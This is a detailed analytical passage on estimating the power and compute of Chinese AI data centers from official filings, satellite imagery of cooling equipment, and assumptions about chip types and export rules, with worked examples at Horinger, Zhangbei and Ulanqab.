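5. Break up systems that exist only on paper. An Lin of Alibaba Cloud, whom ChinaTalk quotes, describes "fake" 10,000-chip systems whose owners have scattered the chips over several data centers. Each building needs its own entry.
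6. Put planned and installed capacity in separate columns, with the date and number format of each figure.

Each entry needs a grade. "Announced" should cover plans, signing ceremonies, open tenders and investment filings. Filings belong here because they mostly record what the developer has declared. "Approved" requires an energy-conservation review or a similar decision by officials. "Under construction" requires a report of work on the ground, an official label like Henan's or a satellite image. "Operating" requires evidence of use, such as electricity data, an energy inspection or a dated report of installed equipment. Energy-conservation approvals lapse if work does not begin within two years, so that is a sensible point to downgrade a project with no further news.

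Applied to some of the sites above, the grades look like this:

| Site | Best evidence | Grade | PFLOPS to count as running |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Unicom park, Qinghai | Xinhua reports racks and compute in place | Operating | 17,000 |
| Yiwu site, phase two, Xinjiang | Envicool reports the start of operation | Operating, on a supplier's word | 7,000 |
| Urumqi park, Xinjiang | 石 reports capacity in use | Operating | 1,021 |
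| China Unicom project, Changji, Xinjiang | 石 reports the start of work in May 2026 | Under construction until someone confirms the November opening | 0 |
| Computing park near Hami, Xinjiang | The 13th Division approved its power supply | Approved, for the power supply only | 0 |
| Urumqi Jiangsuan center, Xinjiang | Reuters found a tender | Announced | 0 |

The Xinjiang sites in the table have about 8,000 PFLOPS running, or 13 percent of the region's goal for 2026. The Changji project would raise the total to 24,000 PFLOPS. The 24,000 PFLOPS that officials advertised in 2025 might fill part of the remaining gap, but that figure may include the Yiwu site, so adding it to the total could count Yiwu twice.

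### Comparison with US permit records

American records give more information than Chinese ones about a data center's power, but less about its chips. County governments issue building permits with addresses and floor areas, and state regulators issue air permits for backup generators. Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the United States, posts its air permits online, including the number and size of the generators. Operators usually buy enough generators to run the whole facility, so the generators' combined output gives a rough upper limit on its power demand. Developers also have more reason to comply with these permits than Chinese cities have to meet their PFLOPS targets, since running more generators than a permit allows risks a penalty, while missing a target may bring only embarrassment.

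Shanghai's 2023 list comes closest to this standard, with an owner, an address and a design power for every project. Comparable records are much harder to find for the western hubs, where the largest sites are. However, Bloomberg could count planned Nvidia chips site by site in Xinjiang because developers had included them in their applications. American permits almost never mention chips, and American developers often apply through shell companies and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. An analyst therefore often starts with better clues about the intended hardware at a hub site than at a site in Virginia, but with a much weaker idea of how many megawatts the building can draw.

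## Confirming a site and estimating its power from satellite images

Documents for the western hubs usually lack power figures, but analysts can estimate them from satellite images. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and large data centers remove it with cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes cooling units on this scale as hard to hide. An analyst who identifies and measures these units can estimate how many megawatts of computing equipment a site can support.

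### From a county to a building

The search moves from free, coarse images of a wide area to expensive, sharp images of a small one.

1. Narrow the search to a county. Public documents often do this already, and other researchers' maps can help. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* finds two main areas in the Zhangjiakou cluster: Zhangbei county in the north, where Alibaba and the data center company GDS have built, and Huailai county next to Beijing, where Tencent and the data center company Chindata have.
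2. Look for freshly cleared land in images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite program. They are free and frequent, but each pixel covers 10 meters by 10 meters, which is enough to show earthworks and new roofs but not cooling units. Huawei's site at Horinger, which covers 398 hectares according to China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023), fills about 40,000 pixels.
3. Buy images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters, or pay a satellite company to take new ones. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer in FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At the lowest price, Huawei's four square kilometers would cost $60, while a county of 4,000 square kilometers would cost $60,000.
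4. Check the sharp images for cooling units, backup generators and a substation. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of all three distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Main hall | Large building with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses look similar, but have trucks and loading bays and no cooling equipment |
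| Cooling towers | Rectangular blocks with a few large round fans | Other fan-topped units can look like towers |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans | Counting the fans takes very sharp images |
| Backup generators | Narrow boxes without fans, in a row beside the hall | Their capacity can be well below the site's peak power |
| Substation | In the United States, an open gray lot with metal frames and transformers | It may supply a neighbor |

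Companies also tend to reuse their data center designs. Epoch AI learned from a news report that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, spotted a large area of cleared land there, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. FAS doubts that matching designs would work without a known location, since the halls can look too generic to identify.

### What makes Chinese sites harder to read

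Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings, where an analyst can recognize them only by the cables coming out. This makes it harder to estimate power by comparing substations, as FAS did for Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. FAS inferred that another of roughly the same size could supply the same amount, and the utility's later statements supported this. In China, an analyst would have to compare plain buildings, usually without a published figure from a utility.

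Maps cause a different problem. IBTimes UK's *China on Google Earth* explains that China's State Bureau of Surveying and Mapping created a coordinate system, GCJ-02, that shifts locations by 50 to 500 meters. Chinese map companies have to use it, according to The Map Room's *China's GPS Shift and Online Maps*. Roads and images therefore line up on their maps, but a foreign map that combines Chinese road data with correctly placed images shows the roads in the wrong place.

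An analyst who copies coordinates from a Chinese map into a foreign satellite viewer may end up looking at the wrong building. An Alibaba campus in Zhangbei measures about 890 by 440 meters, according to boundaries in a copy of Epoch AI's data on the website of Globaïa (2026), a visualization group. A marker 500 meters from the center would fall outside the campus. But the coordinate system doesn't explain every mismatch. The coordinates that FAS and Epoch AI give for an Alibaba data center in Zhangbei are three kilometers apart, probably because they mark separate campuses.

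Public maps can also hide detail. *Beijing-Zhangjiakou, CN* (Berka, John and Flores Soto, 2026), a student atlas of the Zhangjiakou cluster, reports misaligned streets and blurred areas around data centers on Google Maps and Google Earth. Baidu Maps showed locations more accurately but had little information about particular sites. The blurring evidently doesn't affect every available image, because Epoch AI obtained one of Zhangbei sharp enough to show snow inside the openings of cooling fans.

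The shortage of online permits removes a way to check the estimate. At Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. For a Chinese site, there may be only a count of cooling units and a company's press release.

Construction at Horinger may also start before the paperwork is complete. Inner Mongolia Daily's *绿电筑云 算力向新* (2026) reports that the new area lets some projects break ground based on a signed commitment, and that a probiotics factory started about 120 days early this way. If data centers use the same procedure, cleared land could appear in satellite images before an approval appears online.

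### From cooling units to megawatts

Estimating power from floor area is simpler, but the results can be badly wrong. Berka and colleagues' atlas compares an estimated 550,000 square meters of data center floor in the Zhangjiakou cluster with a Swiss site that has 10,000 square meters, 80,000 servers and 40 megawatts of IT power. Scaling up by 55 gives 4.4 million servers and 2,200 megawatts. The atlas gives the same server count, which is more than twice the provincial estimate of 1.72 million that it also cites. But it lists IT power as 121,000 megawatts, the result of multiplying 40 by 55 twice. Even the 2,200-megawatt figure is reliable only if the Chinese halls are as densely filled as the Swiss one.

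Epoch AI starts from the cooling equipment instead. It collected specifications for hundreds of products and worked out how a unit's cooling capacity depends on features that are visible from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the area the unit takes up. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models. Two formulas then convert cooling capacity into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

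Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because power supplies and lighting also give off heat, so the cooling equipment has to handle more than the IT power, though less than the total facility power. Peak PUE, which compares capacities, is usually slightly higher than the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

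A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates the towers' combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit for the site listed the flow of water through the towers, which converts to about 212 megawatts. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, so the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 megawatts.

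Omaha was one of two sites where Epoch AI could find the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimates were almost exactly right for both. For other sites, Epoch AI compared the estimates with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of those values. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same reference data. Further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Epoch AI puts VNET's campus in Ulanqab at 221 megawatts, so the true figure is probably between 158 and 309 megawatts.

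Errors could be larger in China. Most sites in Epoch AI's database are American, and if Chinese cooling units perform differently from those in its product data, every Chinese estimate could be off in the same direction. Adding up many sites would not cancel out this error.

Confusing one type of cooling with another leads to much bigger mistakes. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat per fan than evaporative cooling towers. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because the estimate was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake at a smaller site could produce a plausible estimate.

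Some data centers have little cooling equipment that can be counted in satellite images. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. In Hohhot, China Mobile uses waste heat from a power plant to cool its data center, according to Inner Mongolia Daily. If some of the cooling equipment is at the power plant, counting only the units at the data center would underestimate its power.

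The formulas also estimate capacity, which is more than a site normally uses. Epoch AI estimates that sites use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because equipment is sometimes idle or under maintenance.

### Huawei's Horinger campus, building by building

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) documents Huawei's campus near Hohhot in unusual detail. Huawei held a groundbreaking ceremony there on October 8, 2023. China Daily said the project would include data centers, substations, laboratories and space for over a million servers. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to the same day, in three areas it calls the West, North and South zones.

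Only the West and South zones later had enough cooling for AI. Epoch AI leaves the North Zone out of its estimate, though an estimate based on land area would have included it. The North Zone may contain ordinary servers or some of the laboratories in the original plan.

| Building | What the images showed | Start of operation | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Structure complete in February 2025; fans turning in June 2025; vapor in March 2026 | June 2025 | 42 MW |
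| 4 (South) | Structure complete in February 2025 except for some cooling towers; crane and no vapor in March 2026; fans turning and cars outside in May 2026 | May 2026 | 45 MW |
| 5 (South) | Shell under construction in February 2025; no complete cooling or generators in June 2025; fans turning in August 2026 | August 2026 | 83 MW |
| 2 (West) | Shell under construction in February 2025; structure complete in June 2026 | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW |
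| 6 (South) | Under construction in August 2026 | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 MW |
| 3 (West) | No construction by August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

Buildings 1, 4 and 5 bring the campus to 170 megawatts in August 2026. Building 2 would raise this to 216 megawatts, and Building 6 to 351. Building 6 is unfinished, so the estimate of its power relies on a report that it can hold 100,000 AI chips.

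The best evidence that these buildings are running is colored blur on their cooling tower fans. Satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade appears in a slightly different place in each color. But a few moving fans may only mean that the operator is testing the building. When Epoch AI saw blur on a small number of fans at Meta's site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, with construction equipment still around, it classed the buildings as under test and assumed they would open about three months later. At Horinger it saw blur on "some" fans, but the buildings were structurally complete.

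Vapor above the towers is useful mainly for comparing buildings. On March 5, 2026, it was visible above Building 1 but not above Building 4, where a crane was still standing. The two buildings are on the same campus, so weather can't explain the difference. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. In May, it treated cars outside Building 4 as another sign that the building was operating. FAS considers vehicles weak evidence because they show only that staff are probably there.

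These direct signs led to a large correction. Globaïa's copy of the data, from September 4, 2026, shows four buildings running at Horinger with 241.8 megawatts. At the time, Epoch AI assumed that each building would start three months after its structure was complete. That was nearly right for Building 1, but Epoch AI has since moved Building 4's start from July 2025 to May 2026 and Building 2's from February to December 2026. Building 2's delay accounts for 46 of the 72 megawatts that Epoch AI removed, and lower figures for all four buildings account for the rest.

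Epoch AI also refined its estimate using a local government announcement that Building 2 had completed its acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. It took this as the date of structural completion and added three months for installing servers, which gives December 22. Counting from June, when the structure already looked complete in images, would have given September.

The other local source gave a rack occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the Horinger New Area. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by this rate, so its estimate of 170 megawatts covers only the racks in use. Without the adjustment, the estimate for the three running buildings would be about 224 megawatts.

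This makes the estimate more realistic only if Huawei's buildings are about as full as their neighbors. The neighbors include the state carriers and an industrial park with data centers for 16 financial institutions, whose needs are quite different from Huawei's. An analyst should therefore record both 170 megawatts as the best guess and 224 megawatts as what the buildings could support if full.

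### Snow at Zhangbei and waiting times in Ulanqab

At Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, snow helped show which chillers were running. By September 2025 a large substation was connected to transmission lines, and new chillers looked complete on Buildings 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) therefore counted those buildings as operational, with 85 megawatts. An image from late December showed new chillers on Buildings 4 to 6 as well, but some on Buildings 4 and 5 had snow in their fan openings, which warm air from a working chiller would have melted.

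Epoch AI nevertheless expected Buildings 4 to 6 to be ready by January 3, 2026, less than two weeks later, and raised the total to 169 megawatts. It lists no newer high-resolution image, so half of Zhangbei's power estimate depends on an expectation that a single new image could test. Epoch AI also lists the type of cooling as unknown, which is a reason for caution after the Wisconsin mistake.

Zhangbei also shows a weakness of searching for cleared land. Epoch AI describes the work on Buildings 4 to 6 as an upgrade with new chillers, and the site's earlier record in Globaïa's copy begins with chillers being added to Buildings 1 to 3. When a company converts older halls for AI, Sentinel-2 may show very little change. An analyst therefore needs to buy new high-resolution images of known data centers periodically, even when the sites appear unchanged.

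For VNET's campus in Ulanqab, Epoch AI assumed that buildings began operating three months after they looked structurally complete, the same interval that proved too short for two of Huawei's buildings. Land clearing began in March 2024, and by February 2025 five buildings were under construction, with chillers in place before any roof was complete. Building 1 looked structurally complete in April 2025, so Epoch AI counted its 38 megawatts from July. Buildings 2 and 5 raised the estimated total to 171 megawatts in November, and Building 4 raised it to 221 in December. Even if these start dates were ten months too early, all four buildings would have been running by October 2026.

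The first five buildings each took roughly a year from clearing to operation, while Buildings 6 to 9, in the western half of the campus, are on course to take about two. Both periods are much longer than the 100-day construction time that Caixin Global reported for modular data centers in Ulanqab, so an analyst should base forecasts on the dates visible in images of the same site.

Ulanqab's electricity figures provide a rough check. At Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4, the VNET campus would have a total capacity of about 309 megawatts, and it would draw 186 to 248 megawatts on average if it used 60 to 80 percent of that. Data centers across the city drew 920 megawatts in the first half of 2026, according to local statistics in Caixin Global, so the campus would account for 20 to 27 percent, a plausible share for one of the city's largest sites. If analysts estimated every site in Ulanqab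 this way, comparing the total with the city's figure would show whether the cooling model's estimates are systematically too high or too low in China.

### What imagery can and cannot show

FAS considers satellite images better suited to tracking construction than to monitoring a finished site. Its study lists eight stages to look for: clearing, layout of the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and power equipment, and commissioning. Most of these change the appearance of a large area, but there is much less to see once the data center is complete.

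The study compared company announcements with satellite images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the developer, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first planned to open by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

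The same test would be useful in Ulanqab. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that Envision announced the completion of its 120,000-square-meter campus there on August 6. That area covers 1,200 Sentinel-2 pixels, which could confirm that the building has a roof. A sharper image could show how much cooling Envision has installed and whether the fans are turning, but the number of chips inside would still be unknown.

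FAS suggests that the foundations of a building under construction may show how many rows of racks the operator plans. The roof later hides them, which is a reason to order satellite images early. But images can't show chips, servers or indoor chillers, or how fast a fan is turning. Clouds and smoke can also obscure the site.

The study also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips and a site's power consumption are hard to determine from satellite images. FAS accepts that the images don't show the chips but thinks they allow rough estimates of capacity. For Colossus, Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. That is accurate enough to distinguish a very large data center from a medium-sized one, but not to tell whether an operator has added a few thousand chips. The FAS author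 had also worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis, so the study is not a fully independent test of the method.

Thermal images might eventually give better evidence that a site is operating. They record heat from roofs, chillers and substations, so they could show activity where fan blur is hard to see. The British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which FAS expects to be good enough for useful readings of buildings. Researchers would still need to work out how surface temperature relates to megawatts. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a foreign analyst probably couldn't fly one over Inner Mongolia.

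### What known clusters save the searcher

Knowing the official clusters mainly saves analysts time and money in finding sites. They can begin with a few counties and new areas, and buy high-resolution images only where land has changed. The names of the clusters have been public since 2022, so analysts can also collect images from before construction began. In Mississippi, by contrast, Epoch AI had to wait for a news report to learn which county to search.

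Finding one data center in a cluster often leads to others. Baxtel's *Huawei*, a page in a commercial directory of data centers, lists six China Telecom buildings between 1.4 and 1.6 miles from Huawei's Horinger site. A satellite image order covering 25 square kilometers could include both companies' buildings and would cost $375 at the lowest price FAS gives. But private developers also build near one another. While examining Meta's Prometheus site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

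It is harder to tell which company owns which computing center when many are close together. Inner Mongolia Daily counts 62 computing centers in Hohhot, including ones for Huawei, ByteDance, the video company Kuaishou, banks and the state carriers. A substation between two campuses could serve either or both, and if it is enclosed, there are few clues about which. The analyst has to return to local documents to match each building to a company.

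Buying images of only the ten official clusters would also miss some facilities. Sinocities describes a massive Chindata facility near Datong, which is outside all ten. Datong is in Shanxi, a province with a climate much like that of neighboring Inner Mongolia.

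## Working out which chips a site holds and how much compute they give

Satellite images can show how much power a building's computers could use, but not which chips are inside. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei might hold either 32,000 or more than 190,000 H100-equivalents on the same number of megawatts, depending on which Nvidia chip it uses. An analyst therefore has to find out, or guess, which chips the owner bought. In China, government rules and the limited output of domestic chipmakers narrow the possibilities.

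### From megawatts to compute

The conversion takes two formulas:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip

Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for the chip alone. Server overhead adds the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and IT overhead adds the computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 for every chip and calculates server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other makers, it uses a combined factor of 1.74, taken from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system.

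Zhangbei has an estimated 169 megawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI thinks it uses the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to meet American export limits. Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 watts. With both overheads, each chip needs about 793 watts, so the site could hold about 213,000 of them. An H20 peaks at 0.296 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, so the whole site would peak at 63,000 PFLOPS. An H100 reaches 1.979 PFLOPS in the same format, so Zhangbei has the peak speed of about 32,000 H100s. Both chips run half as fast in FP16, the format used in China's official statistics, so the site would count as about 32 EFLOPS in those statistics.

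Taking chip speeds straight from data sheets can easily double a compute estimate. Nvidia normally quotes speeds with "sparsity", a shortcut that most AI work can't use, so analysts have to halve those figures. Someone who equated Xinjiang's advertised 24,000 PFLOPS with only 12,000 H100s may have forgotten to do this. Chip names can also mislead. A GB200 contains two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that companies announcing 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s.

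### Three Chinese sites compared

Epoch AI has estimated the compute of three large sites in or near the official clusters. The chip count for the VNET campus is derived from its estimated compute in H100-equivalents.

| Site | IT power | Assumed chips | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 213,000 | 32,000 | 190 |
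| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | Ascend 910C and some 910B | 113,000 | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | Ascend 910C | 162,000 | 123,000 | 560 |

Zhangbei and Horinger have almost the same power, but Horinger has two and a half times the compute. Compute per megawatt differs almost threefold between Zhangbei and Ulanqab, far more than the likely error in the power estimates, which is a factor of about 1.4. Identifying the chip is therefore usually a better use of an analyst's limited time than measuring the cooling fans again.

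Epoch AI did not see any of these chips. When it has no direct information, it relies on its estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, and assumes that chips go into use about three months after their sale. This works well for a company that buys mainly one type of chip, but less well for Alibaba, which also develops its own AI chips and could have put some of them in Zhangbei.

The chip type is most certain at Horinger, because Huawei owns the site and makes the Ascend. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which Ascends were available as each building opened. They estimated that the site holds 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. Even so, their 90 percent confidence interval for total compute runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a fourfold range.

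Epoch AI is only guessing that the chips at the Ulanqab campus belong to ByteDance. If the buildings held H20s instead of 910Cs, the campus would have the equivalent of about 42,000 H100s, a third of the published estimate.

Horinger and Ulanqab supposedly use nearly the same chips, yet their compute per megawatt differs by 17 percent. There are too few 910Bs to explain the gap. The published totals imply about 1,500 watts of IT power per chip at Horinger and 1,370 at Ulanqab, so Epoch AI must have allowed for more overhead at Horinger. The higher figure may be more realistic. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of its 910C chips entirely with optical links, using 14 transceivers per chip. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 performs 2.6 times as many operations per watt as this system. In Epoch AI's data, a site with Nvidia's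 B200 has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so a site full of Huawei's system should have about 460. At that rate, the Ulanqab campus would have 102,000 H100-equivalents instead of 123,000.

### One building, five possible chips

The table shows the full range of possible results if Alibaba had filled Zhangbei's 169 megawatts with other chips. Its figures for the power needed per chip come from other sites in Epoch AI's data, some of them from the copy that Globaïa published.

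| Chip | Site used for power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Zhangbei | 213,000 | 32,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Horinger, Building 6 (planned) | 95,000 to 125,000 | 46,000 to 61,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | VNET, Ulanqab | 124,000 | 94,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | An H100 site in Manassas, Virginia | 121,000 | 122,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | Southgate, Melbourne | 76,000 | 192,000 |

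The B300 gives the upper limit. The Melbourne site has 18,400 of them on 41 megawatts, or about 1,130 H100-equivalents per megawatt. That is close to the roughly 1,200 that Epoch AI's figures give for both Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, the two largest American sites by compute. Nvidia could not legally sell the B300 to China while Alibaba was fitting out Zhangbei, so the B300 estimate of 192,000 is very unlikely there. The H200 row is calculated as if the chip draws as much power as an H100, which has the same peak speed.

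The 950DT appears to give less compute per megawatt than the older 910C. Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on supercomputing hardware, lists the 950DT at 1,034 trillion operations per second in 8-bit formats, or about 0.52 of an H100, while Cottier and Bye put the 910C at 0.76. Epoch AI (2026), in a study of Huawei's plans to 2030, explains that Huawei shrank the chip's two main pieces of silicon from about 665 to 400 square millimeters each. Huawei probably did this because smaller pieces are less often defective.

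The forecast for Horinger shows this effect. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 270 per megawatt. The figure would be about 360 if the 135 megawatts are for a full building, because the chip count assumes that only 76 percent of racks are in use. Applying today's ratio of 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt to the new building would overstate its compute by a third or more.

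### Why peak speed undervalues the H20

H100-equivalents measure how fast a chip can calculate when it never has to wait for data, but chips often do have to wait. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains that running a trained model means fetching billions of stored values and doing only a few simple calculations with each. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data to the part of the chip that calculates, then limits the chip's speed.

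Nvidia cut the H20's calculating speed but left it with memory at least as fast as the H100's. For work that depends entirely on memory, Zhangbei's 213,000 H20s would therefore match at least 213,000 H100s, nearly seven times the H100-equivalent figure of 32,000. They would also outperform the VNET campus, which has fewer chips and slower memory. Its 910Cs have a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, according to ChinaTalk.

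Most real workloads fall between these extremes. A model first processes the user's request, a stage called prefill that needs a lot of calculation, and then generates its answer piece by piece, which mainly needs memory bandwidth. H20s are well suited to generating answers but poorly suited to prefill. Zhangbei's value for running models therefore depends on what Alibaba's customers ask for, which outsiders cannot see.

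ChinaTalk also rates the 910C slightly below the H20 for training. This seems inconsistent with the specifications, since the 910C has about five times the H20's peak speed and training usually depends more on calculation than answering users does. It could be true if Huawei's weaker software and slow connections between chips waste most of that advantage. Epoch AI agrees that the software is a handicap. It reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

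An analyst can still compare sites in H100-equivalents, but should also record each site's chip type and memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the measure for lack of a better one, but warns that memory and software are critical to what a chip can do. A foreign government may rank the three sites differently depending on whether it wants to know where China could train its next large model or how many users China can serve.

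### What the two governments allow

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. It also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let them resume. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's peak speed.

Large H200 sales would change the estimates for privately owned sites. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But permission to sell the chips does not guarantee deliveries, and Beijing was discouraging purchases of foreign chips at the same time. After the decision to allow H200 sales, ChinaTalk still described China's imported AI chips as smuggled Nvidia products and legal but weaker ones such as the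 H20. The number of H200s delivered is therefore one of the largest uncertainties for any private site that opened in 2026. Analysts should look for a tender, a filing or a similar record before assuming that a particular site has them.

China's own rules have tightened quickly. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* gives the order of events, based on press reports:

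- In August 2025, Beijing began requiring data centers to buy at least 50 percent of their chips from domestic suppliers.
- By November 2025, it had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded projects. Projects less than 30 percent complete reportedly had to remove Nvidia, AMD and Intel parts.
- The draft plan for a national network, reported in June 2026, would require at least 80 percent domestic technology, including AI chips.

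The 30 percent threshold is useful because satellite images can date construction. If a state-funded building was still a foundation in November 2025, it should now contain domestic chips. If it was nearly finished, it may have kept the Nvidia chips named in its original filing. Checking this helps estimate how many of the 115,000 Nvidia chips that Bloomberg found in developers' plans were installed.

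The 80 percent goal is harder to apply to a site because it comes from a draft and could refer to money, chip numbers or compute. If 80 percent of the chips in a building were 910Cs and the rest H200s, the foreign chips would supply 25 percent of its compute. With B300s instead of H200s, they would supply 45 percent. China may also miss the goal. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that domestic suppliers will cover only about 76 percent of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030, two years after the network is supposed to be complete.

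The November rule makes state-funded sites much easier for outsiders to size. If Zhangbei were one of them, the analyst could drop the three Nvidia rows from the table above, and the range would shrink from 32,000–192,000 H100-equivalents to 46,000–94,000, or from a sixfold spread to a twofold one. Analysts can't narrow the range this way for American sites, since no rule there specifies which make of chip a company must install. In China, the method works only where the operator obeys the rule and buys from Huawei, and some of the best-documented hub sites also use other suppliers.

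### Domestic chips in practice

The cluster at Qingyang fits the official policy best. CCTV News reported in October 2026 that it uses domestic chips as its core. The project under construction there, with 8,800 cabinets and 108,000 PFLOPS, would need about 144,000 of Huawei's 910C chips if the figure is in FP16. That is about 16 chips per cabinet, which is plausible because Huawei's 384-chip system fills 16 racks, an average of 24 chips per rack. The 910C is therefore a reasonable guess for Qingyang, though CCTV did not name a maker, and "core" means there may be other chips too.

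China Unicom's park in Qinghai is a warning against assuming a single chip. A manager there told Xinhua that it had seven brands of domestic AI chips and that their number had passed 10,000. The park's stated capacity is 17,000 PFLOPS. If it had exactly 10,000 chips, each would need to reach 1.7 PFLOPS, more than twice the 910C's FP16 peak and well above the H100's. There are several possible explanations:

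- The park has far more than 10,000 chips. It would need about 22,600 if all were 910Cs.
- The operator measured its capacity in an 8-bit format, which roughly doubles the figure for many chips.
- The 17,000 PFLOPS includes foreign chips, which the manager's count of domestic ones would leave out.

An analyst can't tell which of these is right from the published totals, although all the figures come from the same article.

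Huawei also has competition at the largest scale. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes the Dawning 8000, a system of 100,000 domestic AI chips that the server maker Sugon exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026. The article does not name the chip or a site. With Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, the system would have 76,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Huawei's Horinger campus, but with slower chips it could have far fewer. If one of the hubs holds a system like this, an estimate based on Ascend chips could be badly wrong.

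Buildings that mix makes of AI chip may become more common. At the same exhibition, Lenovo promoted a server design that accepts several makes and lets customers swap them. Swapping chips in a finished hall would change its compute but nothing outside, except perhaps the cooling. But each maker has its own programming tools, and a senior vice-president of the chipmaker Moore Threads complained that adapting software to every supplier costs developers too much. Operators that can choose may therefore prefer to keep each hall to one make.

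Mixing even two types of chip can change an estimate considerably. Suppose Alibaba had followed the 50 percent rule at Zhangbei by installing equal numbers of H20s and 910Cs. Each pair would need about 2,160 watts, so the site could hold 78,000 of each. Together they would provide 71,000 H100-equivalents, more than double Epoch AI's estimate.

### Fewer records to follow

Imported chips leave records outside China. Nvidia has to publish its revenue, and customs offices on both sides of a border record shipments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes how these records can reveal even hidden trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with smuggling. Huawei does not publish comparable sales figures, and chips that go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data center leave no customs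 record.

While Huawei depends on foreign parts, outsiders still have some evidence about its chip supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and Chinese companies have only begun to make it in volume. Epoch AI used unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung products to help estimate how much smuggled memory Huawei obtained, though it calls the result highly speculative. This evidence will become less useful as Chinese memory replaces Samsung's.

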